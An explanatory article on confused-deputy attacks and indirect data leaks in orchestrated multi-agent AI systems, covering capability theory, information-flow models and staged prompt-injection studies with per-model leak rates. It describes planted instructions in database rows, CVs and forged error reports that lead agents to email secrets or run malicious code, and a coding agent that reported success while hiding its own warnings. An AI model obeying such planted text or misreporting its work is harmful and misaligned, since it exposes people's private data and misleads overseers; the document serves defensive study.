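# Confused deputies and indirect information leaks in hierarchical multi-agent AI systems with shared memory

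## Delegation, shared memory and the confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access to a resource and is misled into using it for someone who lacks that access. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the system checks the program's rights, finds them valid and allows the operation. Security researchers have used the term since the late 1980s, first for compilers and later for web services. They now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases, email and web pages and keep some state between steps.

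Organisations have begun to run these agents in groups. An orchestrator splits a task, delegates the parts to specialist agents and combines their answers. The specialists have their own access rights and often leave notes for one another in shared memory, which is any store that several agents can read and write, such as a message board, a database or a common context. A salary or a medical record can then pass from an agent that is allowed to read it to a person who is not, even though each transfer complies with the rules.

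Deliberately designed groups like this are still fairly unusual. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. They found that most organisations have several agents but haven't deliberately connected them. Coding tools are the main exception, since some of them start worker agents and give each a sub-task. But agents that work for different people in one firm also interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a firm may be running a multi-agent system without having planned to build one.

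### The compiler and the billing file

The confused deputy problem got its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, described the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, published in *Operating Systems Review* in October 1988, about eleven years after it happened.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to STAT, a file in SYSX. To let it write there, Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL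 for writing, the operating system found the license and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write any file outside the user's directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper rights in SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but that would protect only one file, and somebody would have to add each new sensitive file to the list. The code was correct until the engineers granted the licence, and to discover that this had made it wrong, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

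In his diagnosis, the compiler failed because it ran with authority from two sources. The user lent it their rights by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. It should have written statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's rights, but it had no way to specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) adds that the compiler was entitled to write to BILL, and in the paper's simplified version it even has a billing duty. The compiler used a right it properly held for the wrong purpose, so an audit that looked only for excessive permissions could have passed it.

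### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program tries to open a file by name, it does not choose which credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails according to whatever rights the program has.

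Tymshare's engineers first tried to patch the system with a new call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the billing file, because a request to write to it under the user's authority would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs held rights over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors", by Hardy's count.

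He came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user gives it a second one for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL has no capability for it to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name doesn't help. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes the same fix in current Unix terms. A small launcher program with few rights opens the debugging file, then passes the compiler a file descriptor, which is a number that refers to the open file.

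Capabilities have limits, some of which their advocates concede. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that holds many capabilities and tries each in turn until one works can be confused in the same way as the compiler, so the programmer must still tie each capability to its purpose. Capabilities do prevent the common case in which someone names a resource they have no right to use and the deputy accesses it with its own authority.

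Miller and colleagues also recount a dispute that bears on shared memory. In 1984 W. E. Boebert imagined a computer with a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level may read public memory but must not write to it, because they could copy secrets there. In his example, a public-level program stores its capability to write to public memory in that same memory. A secret-level program reads the capability, gains the right to write to public memory, and can then leak secrets. Boebert concluded that capability systems could not keep secrets from leaking. Miller and colleagues answer that his design let programs send capabilities wherever they could send data, whereas most real systems keep the two separate, so a program cannot gain a capability by reading memory.

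### Who can tell whom

The same terms apply to agents, with some additions. Delegated authority means access rights that an agent uses on behalf of a person or another agent. In Hardy's system, an engineer had granted the licence explicitly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that delegation to agents is often implicit. A manager who types "triage these tickets" states a goal but does not specify which records the agent may open, who may receive the result or when the permission lapses, so the model fills in these details.

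The survey separates two graphs that engineers tend to draw as one: the delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, and the information graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. Even if an orchestrator narrows the rights it passes down at every step, the answers it receives may contain material it should never have held.

Topology here means the information graph, the pattern of who can send information to whom. Five topologies recur.

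- In a *chain*, each agent is linked only to its neighbours in a line, so four agents have three links.
- A *ring* joins the ends of the chain, which makes four links and gives every message two possible routes.
- A *tree* branches from a root, as when an orchestrator directs two team leaders who each direct workers of their own.
- In a *star*, every other agent is linked to one agent in the middle and to nobody else. The agent in the middle is a hub, because all messages between the others pass through it.
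- In a *complete graph*, each agent can reach every other directly. Four agents then have six links, and *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

### When the deputy is a language model

Prompt injection happens when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the reader to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A model that screens CVs may follow this instruction, even though a person would recognize it as a clumsy trick.

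*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this problem is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so training a model to prioritize real instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC warned, in a passage reproduced in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, that prompt injection may never be completely mitigated. The agency prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Boebert's dispute was resolved by clearly separating data from rights. An instruction is not itself a right,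 but it comes close to being one when the agent reading it already holds rights, and nothing in the text marks where to separate it from data.

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between an AI deputy and Hardy's. First, the AI's decision is probabilistic and depends on the wording of the prompt. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the file every time, so a single test would have exposed the fault, but a model that refuses a request ten times may grant it on the eleventh. Second, authority is spread over more parties: the person who asked, the organisation that configured the agent, the software that runs it, the sub-agents and the services they call. Third, the hostile request arrives as content inside an email or a document, whereas the compiler's user had to type a file name into a command.

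Their worked example shows how these combine. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment or for data to be forwarded. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Reid and colleagues think models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever supplies the prompt, and a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's message as its prompt.

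There is some disagreement about where the fault lies. Quarkslab, a security firm, built a toy medical assistant whose tool fetched any patient's history by number. A logged-in patient asked for someone else's record and got it. A stricter system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in an uploaded web page got past it. Quarkslab then moved the check into the tool, which compared the requested patient with the logged-in one, and the attack failed. The firm concludes that the confused deputy is a failure of authorisation and that better prompts or smarter models will not fix it. Its test used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the attack's success is weak evidence about current models. The conclusion still holds, because the check runs outside the model and its result does not depend on what the model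 has read.

The repair was easy, however, because the policy simply allowed each patient to see one record. A check at a single tool is much less able to detect harm that arises from a sequence of actions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, neither of which is forbidden. They also hold that a strict capability design would make the confused deputy impossible, a stronger claim than Miller and colleagues made. An agent with legitimate capabilities to read the payroll and write to a shared notebook can still copy payroll data into the notebook.

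### Exposure, disclosure and four agents

Whether such a copy does harm depends on where it goes. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. For example, an employee's pay may properly pass from a contract to the payroll office, but publishing the same figure on a public web page violates the norms of the setting it came from.

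Exposure means that sensitive data reaches an agent or internal channel that does not need it. Disclosure means that it reaches a person or system not entitled to it. Leakage covers both. The distinction matters when reading figures because authors define these categories differently. Reid and colleagues, for instance, use "context leakage" for one party's data appearing in another party's context, which may be an exposure or a disclosure depending on who reads that context. They attribute it partly to the fact that developers mostly train models to talk to one user at a time, so the models do not reliably track which information belongs to whom.

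A small invented company makes all this concrete. It runs four agents and a shared memory, M.

| Agent | Can read | Can write or do |
|---|---|---|
| O, the orchestrator | Staff requests, M | Assign tasks to H, S and P; write to M |
| H, for human resources | Salary records, M | Write to M |
| S, for customer support | Tickets written by strangers, M | Write to M |
| P, for publishing | M | Post to a public web page; write to M |

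The company's one firm rule is that no agent may both read salaries and publish. This is ordinary separation of duties, just as the clerk who raises a payment may not approve it. Each agent in the table satisfies the rule when checked individually. H can open the salary records but cannot post, and P can post but cannot open those records.

The organisation chart is a star with O at the hub, but M lets information flow through something close to a complete graph, because any agent can read what another writes there without the note passing through O. Information can therefore leak without an attacker. Suppose O asks H for help with a budget and H leaves a note in M that includes the finance director's salary. S and P can now read a figure that neither needs, which is exposure. If P later uses M to write a post about the company's finances and includes the figure, the exposure becomes disclosure.

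An attacker needs only to submit a support ticket, written in official language, asking the company to confirm the finance director's pay on its public page. S copies the request into M as an open task, O treats it as company business, and H looks up the salary. H is the confused deputy because it has a valid right to read the salary but has no sign that the request came from a stranger.

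## When permitted steps add up to a forbidden disclosure

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the confused deputy into a condition that a program could check. They start from a permission graph, a set *R* of pairs in which (*x*, *y*) means that *x* may access *y*. When an agent opens a resource in the course of a user's task, it is a confused deputy if

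(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In their example, an employee types "show me all employee salaries". The employee doesn't have access to the HR database, but the agent does because it performs administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee is effectively using the agent's access rights. Quarkslab's medical assistant failed in the same way, and the fix amounted to checking the user's authorization before each lookup.

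### A privileged user and a stranger's text

The condition checks whether the person who started the task may read the resource. Suppose the payroll manager in the invented company, who may read every salary, asks O to clear the open tasks in M. One of those tasks is the stranger's request for the finance director's pay, and H looks it up. The pair (manager, salaries) is in *R*, so the permission check passes, and every identity in the log is correct. But the lookup serves the stranger's purpose, since the manager never wanted the figure. OMNI-LEAK, a staged attack on an orchestrated group of agents, exploits this case.

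Siu and colleagues have a separate definition meant to cover this case. They call an action an indirect prompt injection if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's objective. They require both conditions because following an unauthenticated source can be harmless, as when a recipe site says to bake at 350°F. But to apply the definition, a system must know which of an agent's many inputs caused an action, which they regard as an open problem in interpretability.

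It must also judge what serves the user's objective. The manager asked O to clear the open tasks, and the ticket is one of them, so a judge could reasonably decide that the lookup serves her objective. The paper is inconsistent on such cases. In one example, a recipe page contains an instruction about which payment card a shopping agent should use. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective. But their combined formula for a secure action allows instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the action serves the objective, so the same purchase would pass the formula's source test.

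Another option is to check whether the agent making the request has permission to access the resource. Reid and colleagues describe the failure between agents as one where an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Applied mechanically, this test flags too much. O has no right to read salaries either, so the test would count every budget question O passed to H as an attack.

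*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) looks instead at where the request began. A chain of execution starts with a set *C*₀ of actions that the origin may cause, and each later step can keep or shrink this set but never enlarge it. An agent is a confused deputy if a request leads it to take an action outside *C*₀ on a target that the request names. The right to cause an action differs from the right to perform it. For example, a customer may cause a lookup of their own order without having access to the order database. Hardy's compiler could still write its statistics under this rule, because it did so on its own behalf. A stranger's ticket carries no right to cause a salary lookup, so H would have to refuse.

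In theory, this settles the case if the request's origin is passed along with it. In the example, the origin is lost because S rewrote the ticket as a task and O adopted it. Changing whose authority H uses doesn't help either. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers two simple rules. Each agent could inherit the human's full authority, which is more than it needs, or use only its own service identity, which may not be enough to finish the work. Under either rule, H can read the salary, because both the manager and H have that right.

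### Tracing the path

Judging each action correctly would still miss harms caused by combinations of permitted actions. Siu and colleagues acknowledge such combinations but do not formalise them, and their framework covers one agent working for one user.

Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, had already developed a theory of such combinations for files and users. They distinguish *de jure* acquisition, where a user obtains information by using a right to read it, from *de facto* acquisition, where the user obtains it without that right. In their example, Baker cannot read Charlie's file, but Charlie copies it into a mailbox they can both use, and Baker reads the copy. Baker never gains the right to read the file, so the transfer would not appear in a log of who holds which rights.

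Transitive leakage is disclosure through a chain of transfers, each of which the rules allow. These chains can be found by drawing a graph with an arrow from each store to every agent that may read it, and from each agent to everything it may write to. A disclosure is possible if a path of arrows leads from the sensitive source to the outsider. Bishop and Snyder proved that, within their model, someone can learn a file's contents if and only if they can read it directly or such a path exists with an active party at one end of every arrow. Two passive files in a row block the path because neither can copy itself into the other. A program can test any pair of source and recipient in time proportional to the size of the graph.

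The invented company's permissions give fifteen arrows.

| Permission | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Each agent reads its own source | Salaries → H, Tickets → S, Requests → O |
| All four agents write to M | O → M, H → M, S → M, P → M |
| All four agents read M | M → O, M → H, M → S, M → P |
| O assigns tasks | O → H, O → S, O → P |
| P publishes | P → Page |

The transitive closure of this graph contains every pair (*x*, *y*) for which some path leads from *x* to *y*. To compute it for the salary records, follow the arrows outwards one step at a time. The first step reaches H and the second reaches M. The third reaches O, S and P, and the fourth reaches the public page. The path is

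Salaries → H → M → P → Page.

The company's separation of duties rules out only a two-arrow path from Salaries to Page. The graph has no such path, but the leak takes four arrows, so the rule does not prevent it. Repeating the calculation from every starting point shows that the fifteen direct arrows connect 43 ordered pairs, directly or indirectly, because the four agents and M can all reach one another, each of them can reach the page, and each of the three sources can reach all six. One of these pairs is (Tickets, H), which the stranger's request connected through the path Tickets → S → M → O → H. The attack therefore uses one path to carry the instruction in and another to carry the salary out.

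The obvious repair is to split M. Give each specialist a compartment of its own, M_H, M_S and M_P, and let O read and write all three, because it has to combine the answers. P can no longer see what H writes. From Salaries, the arrows now lead to H, then to M_H, then to O. O can pass what it has read to P in a task, and P can publish it:

Salaries → H → M_H → O → P → Page.

The path is one arrow longer, but the pair (Salaries, Page) is still in the closure. The split does help, because every path to the page now runs through O, where a check could stop the salary. To remove the path entirely, the company would have to prevent O from reading H's answers or from sending P anything, and with either restriction O could not do its job as orchestrator.

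### Two permissions per agent

The closure is so large because of the shared store M. If *n* agents can all read and write one store, any agent can pass information to any other with one write and one read. The company grants 2*n* permissions, and these connect all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. With four agents, eight permissions connect twelve pairs, and with ten agents, twenty permissions connect ninety.

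In a tree of seven agents, an orchestrator manages two team leaders, who each manage two workers. Information from a worker in one team reaches a worker in the other only through both leaders and the orchestrator, any of whom can leave it out. If all seven agents share a store, one worker can write the information and the other can read it, with no intermediary able to withhold it. The reachability graph is then complete, although the reporting structure is still a tree.

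With shared memory, unlike direct messages between agents, the writer does not choose the reader. Bishop and Snyder extend their mailbox example to show this. Charlie copies his file into the mailbox, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it, but Abel has meanwhile acquired the right to read the mailbox and reads the copy too. Likewise, an agent that joins a group can read notes written before it joined. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) identifies a further problem with consolidated memory, where a system merges separate notes into one. Every agent that reads the merged note receives sensitive material from several sources, and an access rule that applies to whole notes can no longer separate that material.

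### The confinement problem

Access control decides whether an agent may open something. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares it to a gate and gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one server. Access control has to let the agent have the key, but it doesn't control whether the agent then sends the key elsewhere.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to constrain a service written by somebody else so that it cannot pass a customer's private data to anyone but the customer. He observed that the customer has evidence when the service computes a wrong answer, but usually has none when it leaks data.

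He lists several ways a service can leak data to its owner. If the service has memory, it can keep the data until the owner calls it. It can also write the data to a file that the owner reads, send the owner a message, or encode the data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It can signal another program by opening and closing files in a pattern, which the program detects by trying to open them, or by varying its load on the machine, which the program detects from the system's speed. He sorts these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

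His rules require a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. If it calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. The caller must determine what goes into any legitimate or covert channel that remains, as when a customer works out the bill in advance from a published price list.

A shared memory breaks the first of these rules by design. Lampson's service might be malicious and H is not, but H can leak information by the same routes. Under his rule about untrusted programs, if H must be confined, then so must every untrusted agent that reads its notes. Those agents are O, S and P, and a confined P cannot publish. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which presents a defence for groups of agents, similarly concedes that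 guarantees about information flow depend on confinement, and that the classical techniques may not suffice for agents that act strategically.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoid listing channels by defining security through what an observer can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same sequence with the commands of group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

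view of *u* after *w* = view of *u* after purge(*w*, *G*).

In the company example, the four agents are part of the machine, the payroll clerks who enter salaries are *G*, and a reader of the public page is *u*. The test compares two runs of the system, one as it happened and one with every salary entry deleted. If the page ever differs between them, salaries have interfered with it. The test can detect a leak even when no figures are copied. For example, a post that calls the finance director "well paid by the standards of the industry" contains no number, but if P would not have written it without the salary data, the system fails the test.

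*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts the idea to programs that call language models. Two runs on identical input can produce different text, so comparing single outputs would prove nothing. The revised property instead compares output probabilities and ignores whether the program finishes.

Strict noninterference forbids too much for most organisations. The company may well want its total wage bill on the page, and that total depends on every salary. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studies policices that let information flow from one place to another only through a trusted intermediary. For example, secret documents may reach the public through a "downgrader", but not directly. An action by the secret side may affect the public side only if the intermediary acts in between. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory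 definition, after an incorrect attempt in the 1982 paper. In the company, the intermediary could be a person who approves each post. The definition doesn't specify what that person should approve, and Goguen and Meseguer expressly set aside secrets that someone infers from permitted facts. For example, anyone who knows that a department has only one employee can learn that person's salary from the department's total wage bill.

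### What a path leaves open

Reachability establishes much less than noninterference. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that a path in the graph shows where information could go, but not whether it went there. The graph also doesn't show how often information moves, so an agent that passes on a secret nine times in ten has the same arrow as one that does so once in a million.

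The difference matters even when the chances are small. Suppose that H writes a salary into M in a tenth of tasks, that P reads the note a tenth of the time, and that P then includes the salary in a post a tenth of the time. If these events are independent, one task in a thousand ends in disclosure, and the chance of at least one disclosure over a thousand tasks is about 63 per cent. The graph doesn't contain these probabilities, so someone has to measure them.

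It also flags harmless flows. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that analysts who take the transitive closure of everything that might flow must examine many cases that cannot occur. The problem is worse with language models, because nobody can yet say precisely which inputs shaped an output. A cautious system therefore marks an agent as sensitive once it has read anything sensitive, and marks everything the agent produces afterwards. Security researchers call this label creep. In the company, one salary note in M would mark every agent that read it, and P could then not publish even the opening hours.

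Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, estimated this overhead by simulation, without a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of twenty tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. They then measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, and compared it with the share in an ideal layout, where agents communicate directly wherever the task requires it and nowhere else. With four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points above the ideal in a star, 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A complete graph matched the ideal. In the sparser layouts, agents that only relay a message pick up its label and spread it to work unrelated to the secret.

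A shared store is still hard to protect, because any agent may read a note in M, whereas an agent in the simulated complete graph sends a result only to the agent that needs it. Direct links are also hard to monitor, since their number grows with the square of the number of agents. The measure is only a proxy for lost work, because a marked call is one that a strict policy might block. Even the ideal layout left harmless calls marked, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents can replace a way to remove labels safely, which is the purpose of Rushby's downgrader.

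## Staged attacks on orchestrated agents

A staged attack measures how often one of the possible leaks in a permission graph happens. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small group of agents made up of an orchestrator, a database agent that turns questions into SQL queries and runs them, and an agent that sends email. They planted text where one of the agents would read it and counted how often private data reached the attacker.

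The database holds a public table of employees and departments, and a private table of the employees' US Social Security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user is authorized to see it. For anyone else, the agent cannot discover that the table exists. An outsider who asks the orchestrator for the numbers gets nothing, however persuasive the request, so Quarkslab's fix is in effect already in place.

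The attacker therefore waits for someone with access. Naik and colleagues put the attack text in the department name field of the public table. They deliberately do not specify how it got there, but suggest that a junior employee might be allowed to add rows, or that a company's software might file a customer's complaint automatically. A privileged user then asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in, and a successful attack proceeds as follows.

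1. The database agent reads the planted text along with the department names and treats it as an instruction.
2. It reads the private table, which it may do because the user may.
3. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator and reports that someone must send them to a certain address.
4. The orchestrator adopts this as part of the job and passes the numbers to the email agent.
5. The email agent sends them.

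The database agent trusted a row that a stranger could write, the orchestrator trusted the database agent's account of what the task required, and the email agent trusted the orchestrator. The database agent misused the privileged user's right to read, and the email agent misused its own right to send mail. Both actions pass a permission check, as in the case of the payroll manager who asked O to clear the open tasks.

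The OMNI-LEAK attack takes fewer steps than the one on the invented company because a single agent reads both the attacker's text and the secret. In the company, S reads what strangers write and H reads salaries, so the request has to pass from S to H. OMNI-LEAK's success rates may therefore not carry over to systems that split this access between agents.

### 3,000 runs per model

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts. In three, the attacker claims that work cannot continue until the numbers are sent out. Three others appeal to policy or an audit, three prescribe an answer format that includes the numbers, and one combines these tactics. Each text has two versions. One contains the exact query for the private table, and the other is written for an attacker who does not know the names of the tables and columns (the schema). They tested each version with five harmless questions on three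 databases (of 5, 20 and 100 employees) and repeated each combination ten times, which makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs for each of five models.

A run counts as a leak only if the exact numbers arrive at the exact address. If the database agent reports the numbers to the orchestrator but no email follows, the run counts as a failed attack, even though the orchestrator did not need them. A run that sends them to the wrong address also counts as failed, although that could be a disclosure. The figures therefore understate leakage. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), which tests forged approvals and poisoned memory in a different group of four agents, separately measures whether the attacked agent's judgement failed and whether the final action took place.

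The results are in expected queries per leak, the number of runs divided by the number of leaks, rounded up. Each combination of version and database should have 500 runs, so a value of 500 means a single leak. Naik and colleagues also ran a variant without the email agent, where the attack text contained an instruction for the database agent to copy the numbers into the public table. The table below gives the range across the three databases for runs with an orchestrator.

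| Model | Email, schema unknown | Email, schema known | Public table, schema unknown | Public table, schema known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7–9 | 4–6 | 8–13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14–20 | 9–17 | 24–62 | 3–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34–56 | 17–23 | 42–63 | 8–10 |
| o4-mini | no leaks | one leak in 1,500 runs | 225–500 | 16–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks | 78–500 | 9–12 |

Two of the values behind the email columns are uncertain because the paper gives different figures in different places. The value for GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database with the schema unknown is either 9 or 13, and the value for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the smallest with the schema known is either 17 or 33. Database size had no consistent effect on how often a model leaked, but larger databases lost more data because each successful attack took every number in the table.

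Naik and colleagues report that every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to the email attack, but o4-mini leaked only once in 3,000 runs. On this evidence, it is much closer to Claude Sonnet 4 than to GPT-4.1 mini.

Leak rates also varied widely between texts. With the schema unknown, the single combined text made GPT-4.1 leak once in 10 to 17 runs, while the texts that prescribed a format almost never worked on it. An attacker who could test the texts on a similar system would send only the best one, so the average over all ten underestimates that attacker's likely success rate.

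The figures are too high in another respect, because all five questions concern department names, the field that holds the planted text. Naik and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, that every question leads the database agent to the planted row, and that everyone who asks has access to the private table. In most companies few people would have that access, so a leak would take longer.

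The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92 per cent of the harmless questions correctly without an attack and 65 per cent during the attack with the schema unknown. It leaked data in about 2 per cent of the runs under that attack. An operator who monitored wrong answers would have far more chances to notice the planted text than one who waited for a suspicious email.

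### The same model with a different goal

Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers, and in the logs it consistently identified the planted text as suspicious. But when the attack aimed to copy the numbers into the public table, which anyone with ordinary access could read, the model leaked them once in 78 to 500 runs with the schema unknown. That range is based on very few leaks, about six on the smallest database and one on each of the others. When the attack text contained the exact query, the model leaked the numbers once in 9 to 12 runs, about as often as GPT-4.1.

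The wording and tactics were almost the same for both goals, and the difference appeared in the database agent, before the email agent had received any request to send anything. In one logged run of the copying attack, the model treated the planted text as a real obstacle and looked for a simpler query to get around it. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing, and that an unfamiliar email address triggered this training. They did not test this idea, but their early trials are consistent with it. Those trials used five other attack texts, with no orchestrator and no email. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked once in 5 to 10 runs from databases of employees, patients and card payments, and GPT-4.1 leaked less often in every comparison.

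A model's resistance can also depend on the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether outside text could make a single agent reveal a secret it was told to protect. GPT-4o never revealed the secret in response to obvious requests, but always did when the strongest wordings presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement. Claude Sonnet 4's zeros therefore apply only to the ten texts and one goal tested, and even there, a run of zeros is compatible with a small true rate.

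Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the schema offers little protection. Their email results support this for GPT-4.1 mini, but their copying results do not. When the attacker did not know the schema, GPT-4.1's leak rate fell from one in 8 to 10 runs to one in 42 to 63, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from one in 3 or 4 to one in 24 to 62. Hiding the schema is still a weak defence, because any former employee may know it.

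They also ran the copying attack on the database agent alone, which shows how an orchestrator changes the leak rate. With the schema unknown, GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 runs alone and once every 42 to 63 runs behind an orchestrator. On the two larger databases, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less often behind an orchestrator, going from once every 30 and 39 runs to once every 41 and 62. So a company that tested its database agent without the orchestrator could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

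### How a paraphrase hides an instruction

In a smaller experiment, which gave the most useful result for designers, Naik and colleagues combined their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their leakiest, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the database and email agents, the group leaked once in 6 to 16 runs, not much better than a group with GPT-4.1 mini in every role. When the models switched roles, four of the six combinations of version and database produced no leaks, and the other two produced one leak in 84 runs and one in 250.

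Naik and colleagues attribute this to what the orchestrator received. The database agent paraphrased the planted instruction instead of forwarding it, so the orchestrator got what looked like a request from another agent, with no sign that a stranger had written it. Claude Sonnet 4 could recognise the original text as an attack but never received it. In the invented company, S similarly rewrites a stranger's ticket as an open task.

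The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Swapping the models changed both the database agent and the email agent, and a weaker email agent might also be less likely to object. A cleaner test would keep every model fixed and vary only whether the orchestrator sees the original row or the paraphrase.

### False status reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) had already shown that an orchestrator can be misled through a subordinate it trusts. The paper distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, which covers status reports, error messages and progress notes. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide which agent to call next. If a file is locked, for example, the orchestrator looks for another way to open it.

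Their attack forges this metadata. The attacker writes a false error report into a web page or file, and the agent that opens it passes the report on as though it described the agent's own attempt. The orchestrator then follows the remedy in the report and calls an agent that can run code, which runs the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues cite Hardy and call the first agent a confused deputy, because it turns the attacker's request into a trusted agent's output. The attacker exploits the first agent's credibility, but the permission to run code belongs to the second agent.

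The tests covered three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in five arrangements and with four models from OpenAI and Google. When the attack came from a web page, the groups ran the harmful code in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, depending on the arrangement. These averages do not match the paper's figures for the individual models, which average between 49 and 77 per cent, but the attack often succeeds by either measure. Older prompt injection texts worked in at most 1 per cent of trials. GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked it to directly, but groups of agents built on GPT-4o ran it in more than half of the web page trials.

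An attacker who can run code on a machine can usually read whatever the agents there can read, but Triedman and colleagues also measured data theft directly. Their attack on CrewAI contained instructions to compile a profile of the user from other sources the agents could consult and send it away. It succeeded in 23 to 65 per cent of trials when it came from a local file and in 3 to 27 per cent when it came from the web. Under a GPT-4o orchestrator, replacing a GPT-4o subordinate with the weaker GPT-4o mini raised the success rate from 37 to 65 per cent in the local-file trials but lowered it from 27 to 18 per cent in the web trials. This may be because a weaker subordinate is less likely to notice an attack but also less likely to complete all its steps.

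The logs of several CrewAI runs show that the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it as comments. It then reported success without mentioning the warnings, and the orchestrator, which had received only the report, told it to run the code.

### The 31 per cent figure

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested fourteen kinds of attack on a group of six agents they built to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Four of the fourteen kinds use messages between agents. These had success rates of 36, 28, 34 and 26 per cent, an unweighted average of 31 per cent. This average is separate from the 31.2 per cent that the paper reports for all fourteen kinds together.

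Some design choices raise the average rate. Paul and Nandy ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and kept only the highest rate, so the average may combine the worst results from different models, and a company using a single model could expect a lower figure. They also revised texts that failed in early rounds until the texts got past the target's instructions. This reasonably imitates a determined attacker, but it makes the rate hard to compare with results from OMNI-LEAK's ten fixed texts.

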